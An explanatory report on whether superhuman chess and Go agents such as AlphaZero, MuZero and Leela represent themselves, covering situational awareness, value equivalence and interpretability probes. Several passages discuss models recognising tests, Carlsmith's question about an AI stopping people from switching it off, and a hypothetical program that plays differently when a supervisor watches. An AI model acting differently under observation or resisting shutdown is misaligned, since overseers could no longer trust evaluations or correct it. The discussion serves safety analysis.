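# Superhuman game-playing and control agents that have no model of themselves

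## What the argument says and what counts as a model of oneself

Superhuman game-playing and control agents are AI systems that match or beat the best humans at one fixed task, such as chess, Go or drone racing. They usually learn the task by trial and error. Judging by their design, many of them contain nothing that represents what they are, how their developers trained them or who is in charge of them. Writers on AI risk disagree about how much follows from that.

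Leela Chess Zero, a free chess program developed by volunteers, is so strong that the project runs versions that start with a piece missing to give people a chance. The project's *leela vs gm joel benjamin* (2025) lists grandmaster Awonder Liang's score against the version missing a knight as one win, seven draws and six losses. By December 2025 the handicapped versions had played more than a million games. According to the project's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), they were by then beating grandmasters by significant margins in rapid games when starting without a rook.

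Leela's neural network takes in the position of the pieces and a few facts such as castling rights, and outputs a rating of the position and a weight for each legal move. Neither the inputs nor the outputs can represent a developer, a computer or a training run.

People draw two conclusions from cases like this. The existence claim is that some agents have superhuman skill without self-knowledge. The extrapolation claim is that agents could also have such skill without self-knowledge in open-ended tasks, such as running a company or doing science. A task is open-ended if it has no fixed list of actions, no complete simulator and no automatic score.

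One good example establishes the existence claim, and a critic can dispute it only by arguing that the trained network acquired self-knowledge that its designers never put there. The extrapolation claim needs more support, because its defender has to show that companies and laboratories resemble board games in whatever respect makes self-knowledge unnecessary in those games. More examples from board games would do little to show this. Even if somebody could build a system without self-knowledge for business, it would not follow that businesses would choose it over a system that represents its own situation.

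*AGI safety from first principles* (2020), a series of essays by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, contains early versions of both ideas. Ngo borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's phrase "competence without comprehension", which fits insects that sustain complex societies by instinct, and says it probably also applies to AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, programs that play the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2. He then imagines an agent that plays the stock market very well without understanding how its trading affects society. Ngo does not argue that such an agent would beat one that did understand. He gives a reason to doubt it in the same essay, where he says that agents that strategise about the long-term effects of their actions will generally do better in complex, open-ended environments.

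### How these agents learn

Most of the systems in this report learned by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error towards a numerical reward. In chess the reward comes only at the end of the game and is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training produces a policy, the rule the agent uses to turn what it observes into an action. Many programs also learn to estimate the value of a position, which is the final result or total reward to expect from it. If a program wins from some position 70% of the time, draws 20% and loses 10%, the correct value is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6.

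In games, the experience often comes from self-play, in which a program generates training data by playing against copies of itself. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019) traces how Google DeepMind came to rely on self-play. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, had learned from both professional games and self-play. A year later, AlphaGo Zero learned from self-play alone and beat AlphaGo. AlphaZero then used a similar design to beat top programs in chess, shogi and Go.

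The "self" in self-play means only that the training software uses copies of the same network for both players. Neither copy receives any input indicating that its opponent is a copy. The word still misleads people. *Leveling the Playing Field*, for example, quotes a press article that described the step from AlphaGo to its successors as an AI becoming "smart and self-aware".

Some agents also have a world model, a representation that predicts what follows from an action in a given state. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) uses an agent called PlaNet to show how an agent plans with such a model. PlaNet learns a transition model, $p(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$, which gives the probability of a state given the previous state and action, and a reward model, $p(r_t \mid s_t)$. At each step it generates many possible action sequences, uses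 the transition model to predict where each would lead, adds up the rewards that the reward model assigns along the way, and refines its plan towards the sequences that score well. The formulas include the agent's actions, as $a$, but have no term for the agent itself.

### Three kinds of self-model

A self-model, in the broadest sense, is any internal representation of the agent itself. That covers at least three things which can come apart.

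A body model represents how the agent's own hardware responds to commands. Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026), in *Just aware enough*, cite a soft robot that combines sensors for its own posture with sensors for its surroundings, so that it can "imagine" its position when it has no camera image. They also describe a test with a swarm of warehouse robots that varied how precisely the robots could locate boxes and whether they could only detect a fault in themselves or also diagnose it. The swarm was not most efficient when the robots had the most information of both kinds, so a designer can give robots too much of this bodily self-knowledge.

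Self-prediction is a representation of what the agent itself will choose. The clearest examples come from language models. Betley and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), showed that models can describe their own habits, such as preferring high-risk decisions or writing insecure code, although nobody had explicitly trained them to describe these habits. Game programs are harder to classify, because any program that looks several moves ahead has to assume something about its own later moves.

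Situational awareness is a system's knowledge that it is an AI, how it was trained, who oversees it and whether someone is testing it. Cotra (2023), in *"Situational Awareness" Makes Measuring Safety Tricky*, describes a model that understands it is a model, has some idea of what its training data looked like, and can guess what the people rating its answers want to see. She calls the concept fuzzy and expects it to break down into finer measurements. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann add that researchers can test for it through behaviour, and that it is unrelated to awareness as philosophers or psychologists use the word, so the term does not imply consciousness.

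*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes one of the simplest tests, in which a model must answer in German if it is an AI and in English if it is not. Harder tests concern the model's circumstances. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed twelve language models transcripts from a pool of 746, some from safety and capability tests and some from real use, and asked which was which. Given one transcript of each kind, the models ranked the test transcript as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

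That experiment measures what models can recognise when asked. There is also some evidence about whether they use this knowledge unasked. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's audit of its model Claude Mythos 5.2 looked inside the network for signs that the model was treating a situation as a test. In 43% of transcripts, the audit connected such signs to a concrete choice the model made. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little indication of which way those choices went, or by how much.

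The dispute over game programs is mainly about situational awareness. A robot arm's good model of its own body is not evidence against the view that self-knowledge is dispensable, or for the view that running a company requires it. A controller's task alone doesn't determine whether it has situational awareness. *SayDo* (2026) put general-purpose language models in charge of simulated robots and gave them hazardous tasks. Among episodes with visible reasoning, the models appeared to suspect a test in 6% of those where they steered the robot step by step and 19% of those that consisted of a single exchange. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation and that the right answer might be to refuse, but it poured the liquid anyway. A controller trained only to pour would not have suspected a test.

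### Where the definitions disagree

Two people can agree on every fact about a chess program and still disagree about whether it is self-aware. Steven Byrnes comes close to giving both answers himself in *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019). He calls a system self-unaware if its world model does not contain itself, any part of itself or any of its own consequences as specially flagged entities. By this definition, he says, a traditional reinforcement learner is self-aware, because its models contain a special concept of "its own actions". The action variable $a$ in PlaNet's transition model would be enough to make PlaNet self-aware in this sense.

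Byrnes's candidates for self-unawareness included a future descendant of GPT-2, the text-predicting language model that OpenAI released that year. Under his definition, then, an ordinary game-playing learner counts as self-aware and a large text predictor does not. The result is reversed if the criterion is situational awareness, because the game player has none and the language models of 2026, which descend from that line of work, have a good deal. Those models have also been trained with reinforcement learning, so they are not quite the systems Byrnes had in mind. One commenter objected at the time that a predictor of that kind could well end up modelling itself, since it helps to know that one affects the world.

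Byrnes presented the post as brainstorming and later withdrew one of his own examples. In the discussion below the post, he also adopted a more demanding definition of self-awareness. He distinguished "Algorithm Land", the realm of a program's variables and functions, from the real world of atoms, and defined self-awareness as knowing that the two are connected. A chess program is not self-aware by this definition, because it searches only through consequences inside Algorithm Land and cannot reason about the transistors whose switching physically produces its moves.

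The same commenters pressed Byrnes on whether this keeps a program's effects contained. One recalled a learning system that won a contest by using so much memory that rival programs on the same machine ran out, though it had no representation of those rivals. Byrnes granted that a system can stumble on such tricks and repeat them. But he claimed that only a system that models the real world can look for them in advance, and that this is the unusually dangerous case. The distinction seems right to me, but it means that a system without such a model can still do harm.

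Other definitions vary more widely. Meertens and colleagues use "self-awareness" in a minimal sense, for a system's ability to monitor its own physical states, so a robot that notices a broken motor has some. Ngo reserves the word for understanding that one is part of the world and that one's behaviour affects it. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) ranks situational awareness on a single scale with five levels, from lowest to highest: recognising oneself as an AI, telling contexts such as testing and deployment apart, understanding one's training, reasoning about how one's outputs affect one's own future, and predicting one's own behaviour. This scale may suit language models, but it suits game programs badly, because a program that anticipates its own later moves partly meets the highest level without meeting the lowest.

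### Planning and strategic awareness

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) provides the most useful classification for game programs, and it largely avoids the word "self". A system engages in agentic planning if it uses a model of the world to make plans that serve its objectives, and then carries them out. A system qualifies, whatever its algorithm, if it fits this description closely enough for the description to predict what it does. AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero (a later DeepMind program that learns its own model of the game) qualify, while thermostats and forest fires do not. Carlsmith leaves AlphaStar open because it carries out long, flexible strategies but may not represent their long-term consequences.

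Strategic awareness is the further condition that a planner's models are broad and accurate enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over humans and the real-world environment. Carlsmith offers two test questions for a system to answer about itself: what would happen if it gained more computing power, and what would happen if it tried to stop people from switching it off? A strategically aware planner could answer these about as well as a human can, and would use the same models to choose its actions. AlphaGo does not meet this condition because its models are "limited to the Go board", and Carlsmith thinks that self-driving cars don't meet it either. AlphaGo is the only game program he names at this point, but the same reasoning applies to AlphaZero when it plays chess.

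Strategic awareness overlaps with situational awareness but is not the same. A system must represent itself to answer the question about being turned off, but much of what there is to know about power concerns governments, markets and computers in general. Ngo's essays raise the possibility of an AI that learns from abstract third-person data and develops a highly sophisticated model of the world that omits itself and its outputs. Such a system would know a great deal about power but nothing about its own position. A chess program lacks both kinds of knowledge, so it is a clear example for the existence claim but is of little help in finding out which kind an open-ended task would require.

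Carlsmith's argument that AI may seek power depends on planners that can represent power, since only they can work out that more power would help with almost any objective. If planners that represent as little of the wider world as AlphaGo does could do the valuable work of an economy, catastrophe from power-seeking would be much easier to avoid.

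## What AlphaZero and MuZero are designed to represent

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which rates positions and suggests moves, with a search that uses the network to look ahead. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) lists every input to the network, so anyone can check whether any of them concern the program itself.

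### The network's inputs and outputs

In chess, AlphaZero's input is a stack of 119 planes, each a grid the size of the board. Twelve planes mark where the pieces stand, one for each type of piece on each side, and two show whether the position has come up before. AlphaZero receives these fourteen planes for the current position and each of the previous seven, which makes 112. The remaining seven planes each repeat a single number across the grid. They encode the colour of the player to move, the number of moves played, both sides' castling rights (four planes) and the number of moves without progress, fifty of which make the game a draw.

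Go needs only 17 planes, which show each side's stones in the last eight positions and the colour of the player to move. Neither list includes the time left on the clock, who the opponent is or how many training games the program has played.

The labels "own" and "opponent" for pieces are the closest these inputs come to representing a self, but "own" pieces are those of whichever player moves next. AlphaZero orients the board to that player's perspective, and the labels swap after every move. When it searches through possible replies by a rival program such as Stockfish, the rival's pieces go into the "own" planes.

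The network has two outputs. The policy output, $\mathbf{p}$, assigns a probability to each of 4,672 chess moves (73 ways of moving from each of 64 squares), and the program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero. The value output, $v$, estimates the final result as a number between −1 and +1.

AlphaZero also has the rules of the game. The search uses them as a perfect simulator to compute the position that follows each move and to detect when a game has ended.

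### One step of the search

During training, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations before each move. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves through positions the search has already examined until it reaches a new one. The network evaluates the new position, and the program averages this value into its record for every move that led there, counting a good result for one player as a bad result for the other.

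At each position along the way, the simulation takes the move with the highest score. Wu, Guei and colleagues (2023), in *MiniZero*, an open-source framework for training such programs, write the score of a move $a$ in position $s$ in this form:

$$Q(s,a) + c \cdot P(s,a) \cdot \frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(s,a)}$$

$Q$ is the average value of the simulations that have gone through the move, and $P$ is the move's prior, the probability the policy output gave it. The move's visit count so far is $n$, the total for all moves in the position is $N$, and the constant $c$ sets how much weight the search puts on exploring.

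Suppose a position has three legal moves, the search has visited them 100 times in all, and $c$ is 1.5. With invented figures, the scores are as follows.

| Move | Average value $Q$ | Prior $P$ | Visits $n$ | Exploration bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.2 | 60 | 1.5 × 0.2 × 10/61 ≈ 0.05 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.4 | 30 | 1.5 × 0.4 × 10/31 ≈ 0.19 | 0.69 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.4 | 10 | 1.5 × 0.4 × 10/11 ≈ 0.55 | 1.00 |

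The next simulation explores C, even though C has the lowest average value, because the network gave it a high prior probability and the search has rarely visited it. Each visit to C shrinks its bonus. If C's average stayed at 0.45, C would receive fourteen visits in a row before B's score overtook it.

When the search stops, the program uses the visit counts to choose its move. If it stopped at the point in the table, the visit shares would be 0.6 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.1 for C. In training, AlphaZero picks a move at random with these probabilities, which gives it a variety of games to learn from. In a match, it plays the most visited move, A.

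### The policy output as self-prediction

The visit shares have a second use, as the training target for the policy output. Silver and colleagues adjust the network's weights, $\theta$, to reduce this loss:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\|\theta\|^2$$

Here $z$ is the final result of the game and $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ is the list of visit shares. The last term discourages large weights, and its $c$ is unrelated to the constant in the search rule. For a position the network rated at 0.5, the value error is 0.25 if the player to move went on to win and 2.25 if that player lost.

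The middle term measures how far the policy output was from the search's visit shares. In the example, the priors were 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 and the visit shares were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which gives a loss of 1.33. The lowest possible loss is 0.90, which the network would reach if its output matched the visit shares exactly. Training therefore raises the probability of A and lowers the other two, C most of all. In the next similar position, the search starts from these new priors, and its visit shares become the next target. The visit shares usually favor better moves than the priors did, although Wu and colleagues note that this isn't guaranteed unless the search tries every legal move at the root.

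The policy output learns to predict what the program's own search will choose. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues write in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that AlphaGo Zero's network learns to predict "AlphaGo's own move selections" and the winner of AlphaGo's games. The value output is also a kind of self-prediction, because it learns from the results of self-play to estimate how the program's own play will turn out. If a position is winning in theory but the program usually fails to win from it, the correct value under this training is low.

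The definition of self-prediction left open whether a program that looks ahead represents its own later choices. AlphaZero does, but only narrowly and not very accurately. In the AlphaGo Zero experiments, a player that followed the policy output without any search had an Elo rating (a standard measure of playing strength) of 3,055, compared with 5,185 for the full program. A gap of just 200 points means that the stronger side wins about 75% of the time. The ratings don't show whether the network mispredicts many of the search's choices or only a few decisive ones. The network's predictions also lag behind the current program, because the network trains on games that slightly older versions of itself played.

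More importantly, nothing marks the prediction as being about the program. The AlphaGo Zero team also trained a network of the same design to predict human experts' moves. In another experiment, they trained four networks on a fixed collection of AlphaGo Zero's games, then turned each into a player by adding the search. These four learned to predict another player's moves, but with the same loss function that AlphaGo Zero had used. A network that predicts its own program's moves can therefore have the same design and loss as one that predicts another player's. They differ in where the games came from, and the network receives no input about that.

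The search also uses one network for both players. To consider the opponent's reply, it flips the board and uses the same policy and value outputs, so it plans as if the opponent would evaluate the position the same way. Stockfish evaluates positions differently, but AlphaZero still beat it. One could fairly call the policy output a model of how a strong player would continue, though it is most accurate about AlphaZero itself. Self-AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans using predictions of its own future actions, takes self-prediction much further. But even a perfect prediction of AlphaZero's next move would not include any information about who trained the program or who can switch it off.

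### MuZero and value equivalence

AlphaZero's simulator contains a board game and nothing else, because its designers wrote it that way. MuZero is a harder test, because it has to learn its own simulator, and in principle it could learn to represent other things as well. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it from three functions, which they trained together:

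- The representation function, $s^0 = h(o_1, \dots, o_t)$, turns past observations, such as board positions or video game screens, into a hidden state, which is an array of numbers.
- The dynamics function, $r^k, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k)$, takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state.
- The prediction function, $\mathbf{p}^k, v^k = f(s^k)$, produces a policy and a value from a hidden state, much as AlphaZero's network does from a board.

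The search works almost as before, except that $g$ replaces the simulator. (The constant $c$ now grows with the number of visits, but over 800 simulations it only rises from 1.25 to about 1.29.) MuZero can check which moves are legal in the actual position but not in the later positions it searches. For those it relies on the network, which quickly learns not to predict moves that never occur in its games. The search also doesn't recognise the end of a game, so it can continue past checkmate, and the network is trained to keep predicting the same result from there.

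To train MuZero, the developers take a position from a recorded game and feed the next five actions through $g$. At each step, the loss compares the predicted policy with the share of visits the search gave each action, and the predicted value with the result that followed. In Atari games, which award points along the way, it also compares the predicted and actual rewards. No term in the loss compares the hidden state with the real board or screen. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the agent can "invent, internally, the rules" that make its planning most accurate.

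The theoretical name for this is value equivalence. Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, defines it by means of the Bellman update, a basic operation in reinforcement learning. For a policy $\pi$ and a function $v$ that assigns values to states, the update is

$$(\mathcal{T}_\pi v)(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\,r + \gamma\, v(s')\,\right]$$

The Bellman update for a policy $\pi$ is the expected immediate reward plus the value of the next state, $s'$, discounted by $\gamma$, when the agent acts according to $\pi$. The factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. Two models are value equivalent, with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions, if they give the same updates for every policy and function in those sets. Larger sets make this requirement stricter. Grimm argues that value equivalence underlies MuZero's success.

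Suppose a video game shows a drifting cloud that never affects the score. A model that predicts the whole screen has to track the cloud, but a value-equivalent model can leave it out because the cloud's position doesn't change the reward or the value of the next state. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) describes this as an advantage over classical methods, which may model irrelevant aspects of the environment. If the screen also showed the programmer sitting next to the computer, MuZero could leave out the programmer for the same reason.

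*Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that learning to predict costs, without ever reconstructing the observations, can produce a nearly optimal controller from a finite amount of data. The proof covers a textbook control problem in which the system is linear, the noise is Gaussian and the controller has to keep a quadratic cost low. One of the paper's two methods closely resembles MuZero's. However, the proof assumes that every part of the system's state eventually affects the cost. It therefore shows that predicting costs can be enough to find what matters to the cost, but is less informative about what happens to hidden facts that don't affect it.

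In practice, MuZero does not achieve full value equivalence. In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues trained 80 agents on three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a simulated spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout. They compared the rewards that each agent's model predicted for a sequence of actions with the actual rewards. The predictions were very accurate over a step or two, but the errors grew with the length of the sequence and were larger for sequences the agent was unlikely to choose. A model from a given stage of training was also most accurate about the agent's behaviour at that stage.

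He and colleagues then gave the search equal priors for all actions, so that it explored the learned model freely, and replaced the value output with simulated play. Planning failed completely in the spacecraft task and in Breakout. They concluded that the policy output normally keeps the search in the region where the model works. MuZero's world model therefore depends heavily on MuZero's own habits, and is least reliable at predicting what would happen if the agent acted in ways it usually doesn't. Somebody studying the model's errors could learn a good deal about those habits, but MuZero has no output that reports them. It stays within the reliable region because its priors favour familiar actions.

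Value equivalence allows a network to leave out information but does not require it to. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues, 2021) found that an agent learning to drive a car up a hill had largely recovered the layout of the car's positions and speeds, though its training did not require this. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) decoded recognisable boards from hidden states a few moves ahead. In both cases, though, the recovered information came from the input and was useful for predicting the result.

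### Why constant facts are not learned

The usual argument for the absence of situational awareness in these programs is that the facts about their training and their overseers never vary in the input and never help to predict the result, so training does not reward the network for encoding them. The squared error in the value loss makes this precise. Let $x$ be the network's input and $D$ some further fact. The best prediction from $x$ alone is $\mathbb{E}[z \mid x]$. If the network could also take $D$ into account, its average squared error could fall by at most

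$$\mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{Var}\left(\mathbb{E}[z \mid x, D] \mid x\right)\right]$$

The possible gain is the amount by which the expected result still varies with $D$ once the input is known. The gain is zero if $D$ is the same in every training game, as is the fact that DeepMind developed AlphaZero. It is also zero if $D$ varies but makes no difference to the result. For example, AlphaZero's training used 5,000 specialised processors to generate games, and which of them played a given game made no difference to who won. The gain is zero for the policy output too, because neither fact helps to predict which moves the search will visit. If anything, the penalty on large weights slightly discourages storing useless facts.

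A constant fact can still shape what the network does. In Go, White receives extra points, called komi, as compensation for moving second. AlphaGo Zero has an input plane showing whose turn it is because, as *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) explains, the komi "is not observable" from the stones. With a fixed komi, this plane is enough to show whether the player to move receives the extra points. The network's ratings of close positions take those points into account, but the size of the komi appears nowhere in its inputs or outputs. If the training games used many different komi values, the network would also need the value as an input to rate close positions well.

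Some details of training leave traces in what the network learns. AlphaZero adds random noise to its priors during training so that it tries unusual moves, and its value output therefore learns the results of slightly erratic play. AlphaGo Zero ended a practice game as soon as the search's estimate fell below a threshold and counted it as a loss for the side that resigned. A low estimate could therefore cause the loss that confirmed it. Developers can check for this problem by playing some games to the end, but the network cannot distinguish a resignation from any other loss.

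AlphaZero's treatment of very long games is harder to fit into the argument. Silver and colleagues stopped chess and shogi games that went beyond a maximum length and scored them as draws. This limit was part of the training set-up, not a rule of either game, but it affected the result, and the number of moves played is one of the network's inputs. Because the limit was the same in every game, giving it to the network as a further input would add nothing, so the gain in the formula is zero. But the formula only measures what a fact would add to the inputs, and here the existing inputs are enough. Near the limit, a high move count predicts a draw, so training does reward the network for learning that such games end in draws. How strongly it does so depends on how many training games lasted that long.

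The argument therefore supports only the claim that these programs can't learn a training fact as a fact about training. They can still learn it as a regularity of the game. AlphaZero could learn the cut-off, but only as a count after which the game is a draw, the same way it learns the fifty-move rule. Nothing in its data indicates that the fifty-move rule comes from the laws of chess and the cut-off from DeepMind's engineers.

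Networks often contain information that their training did not reward them for representing, so a lack of reward does not prove that the information is absent. The noise, the resignations and the cut-off all affect the games, so the network may have learned something about them. Only examining the trained network can show what it learned. The network is much less likely to represent facts such as who its overseers are, because it starts from random weights and receives only games, which do not contain that information.

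### Changes to the inputs that would break the argument

MuZero's designers added inputs wherever these helped prediction. For chess, they extended the history from 8 positions to 100 so that the network could predict draws correctly. For Atari games, they included the agent's last 32 actions, because an action there does not always have a visible effect on the screen. The Atari version thus receives a small amount of information about the agent itself, in the form of a record of its recent actions, and training rewards it for using that record.

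A larger step would be to vary the number of simulations during training and give the network that number as an input. Suppose that in a certain kind of position, against an opponent with fixed settings, the program wins 70% of its games and loses 30% with 800 simulations, but wins 40% and loses 60% with 50. The correct values, win rate minus loss rate, are 0.4 and −0.2. If both settings are equally common and nothing in the network's input indicates which is in use, its best prediction is 0.1. Each correct value is 0.3 away from that prediction, so adding the number of simulations as an input would reduce the average squared error by 0.09. In the published training runs for board games, the number was always 800, so the input would not have reduced the error.

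A network with this input would learn how its results depend on computing power. That would crudely answer one of Carlsmith's two test questions for strategic awareness, namely what would happen if the system gained more computing power. The program could not act on the answer while its only actions were chess moves. If the developers added an action that gave something up in exchange for extra simulations, the search could favor it wherever the gain exceeded the loss.

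The same could happen with oversight. Suppose a supervisor watches half of the training games and scores any win with a certain opening as a loss, and one extra input plane shows whether the supervisor is watching. If the opening is strong, the program would learn to avoid it when watched and play it otherwise. The network would use the plane like any other input that affects the result, such as castling rights, although from outside its behavior would look like awareness of being observed. Without the plane, it could only learn a single compromise for both situations.

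So the argument fails only if the inputs reveal a fact that varies and that fact affects what the network learns to predict. These two changes would be enough to make a program behave differently under supervision. The program still would not know that supervisors are people, or that it is a program running on a computer, because learning this requires data that connects the number in the plane to the rest of the world. Language models do receive such data. Their training text contains many descriptions of AI companies, training methods and tests, and knowing about these helps them predict the next word.

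## What has been found inside the trained networks

Researchers examine a network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, to find out what it has learned, because it can contain information that its training did not reward. They mainly use probing and activation patching.

### Two ways to examine a network

A probe is a small model trained to predict a fact about the input from a network's activations. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a chess network represents the bishop pair, meaning that the player to move still has both bishops. The researcher runs thousands of positions through the network, records the activations $\mathbf{z}$ at one layer and labels each position 1 or 0. The probe learns weights $\mathbf{w}$ and a constant $b$ so that $\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{z} + b$ predicts the label. If it also predicts the labels of new positions, the layer contains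 the information in a form that a linear function can extract.

Researchers keep probes simple because a powerful probe could compute the answer itself. They also train the same probe on the raw input, or on a copy of the network with random weights, and attribute only the accuracy above that baseline to what the network learned. For a concept with a numerical value, the usual score is $r^2$, which is 1 if the probe predicts every value exactly and 0 if it does no better than always predicting the average.

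A probe can find information that the network does not use, so researchers test for use with activation patching. They run the network on a position and on a slightly altered version, for example with one pawn removed, then copy a few activations from the altered run into the original one. If the output changes a lot, the network was using information in those activations. Studies usually report the change in a move's log odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between its probability and the combined probability of all other moves. A move that starts at 50% drops to 27% if its log odds fall by 1, and to 12% if they fall by 2.

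### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, probed AlphaZero's chess network for concepts that people use. Many came from Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation formula, which scores features such as king safety and mobility. The team added 116 of its own, such as forks and pins. Using positions from 100,000 human games, it trained a separate probe for each concept at every layer and at many points during the network's training.

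AlphaZero was trained without human games, yet the probes could predict many of these concepts from its activations. After 64,000 training steps, a probe placed after ten layers predicted Stockfish's overall score for a position with an $r^2$ above 0.75. Many concepts began to appear at around 32,000 steps, when the network's opening moves were also changing quickly. A second training run gave similar results.

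The network also looks ahead to some extent without the search. Probes could detect from its activations whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, and they became more accurate in later layers. McGrath and colleagues found another sign of this in the mistakes of a probe that predicted Stockfish's score. In the 12 extreme cases where the prediction favored White more than Stockfish's score did, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore such captures because its search follows exchanges to the end, whereas AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through one.

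Several pawn concepts were hard or impossible to read with probes. Information about threats was clearest in an early layer and faded in later ones. The probes used only a small share of the activations and could miss information spread widely across a layer, so a low score is weak evidence that a concept is absent.

Probes like these can find only what a researcher has thought to label. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero for concepts without using labels. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with inferior lines from the same position. Then they looked for a vector $\mathbf{v}$, with as few large entries as possible, that satisfied

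$$\mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{z}^{+}_{t} \ge \mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{z}^{-}_{t}$$

at every step $t$, where $\mathbf{z}^{+}$ are the activations along the preferred line and $\mathbf{z}^{-}$ those along an inferior one. For concepts that a good plan avoids, they reversed the inequality.

The team kept a vector only if example positions chosen with it could teach a weaker version of AlphaZero to find the right moves in new positions. This test eliminated 97.6% of the vectors. The team then dropped 27.1% of the rest because activations from human games could account for them about as well as activations from AlphaZero's games.

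Four grandmasters then tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The published percentages and puzzle totals imply these counts:

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
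| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Together the grandmasters went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to solving 24 of 52. The sample was small, and no comparison group practised on ordinary puzzles. The second set may also have been easier, since difficulty varied. A puzzle counted as solved if the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move, and some players mentioned that move in their notes but picked another.

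The grandmasters' comments give a better idea of what the concepts were. In one puzzle, a grandmaster wanted to put a bishop on e3 immediately. AlphaZero first played it to g5, provoking Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king and made a queen sacrifice possible several moves later. The grandmaster called the idea clever. It was an idea about chess, though it may have been new to human players.

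This search was unlikely to find a representation of anything other than chess, although a search without labels could in principle do so. It kept only vectors that separated good lines from bad ones and helped another network choose moves, so it would have discarded anything in AlphaZero's network that had no bearing on the next move.

### Future moves in Leela's network

AlphaZero's search looks ahead by design, so evidence that a network looks ahead on its own must come from a network running without search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the policy output of Leela Chess Zero, which has a rating above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess even without search. Leela's network has separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so the team could replace the activations for one square at a time.

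The team started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker version did not, since these were the most likely to need look-ahead. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The study counts each player's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third.

In layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. The first move's landing square and the altered square also matter, for obvious reasons. Among the other 61 squares, patching even the most influential one in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

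Jenner and colleagues also found part of the mechanism. An attention head is a component that passes information between squares, with an attention weight for every pair of squares. One head in layer 12 often passed information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting the attention weight for that pair to zero reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 attention weights together. A probe predicted the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a network with random weights.

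Leela plays the third move as well as the first, so the result could reflect self-prediction. It could equally reflect a representation of what any good player should do, because the study kept only puzzles that Leela solves, where Leela's move and the best move are the same.

The puzzles were also unusual in that all were difficult and tactical, and in 83% of them the first two moves landed on the same square, usually because the opponent captured a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. The team did not test whether the network compares several lines of play.

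*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined that question for moves further ahead. In about 2,200 longer puzzles, a probe's accuracy fell with each later move. For the seventh move it was low, but still higher than for a random network. The same attention head in layer 12 was also important for the fifth and seventh moves in some types of puzzle.

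To test whether Leela compares lines, Cruz used 609 puzzles with two good first moves, each of which Leela gave a probability of about one half. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. This is expected if the network compares the two lines, but Cruz could not determine whether it was planning or sophisticated pattern matching. Probes suggested that the network contained information about the opponent's replies, but patching the squares of those replies had no significant direct effect when they differed from the squares of Leela's own moves.

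### Correct solutions that the network does not play

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined what happens when Leela gets a puzzle wrong. They converted the activations at each layer into move probabilities by leaving out the contribution of all later layers. In many puzzles, a middle layer ranked the correct move first, but the final output ranked a different move first. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, along with 23,601 that the network solved.

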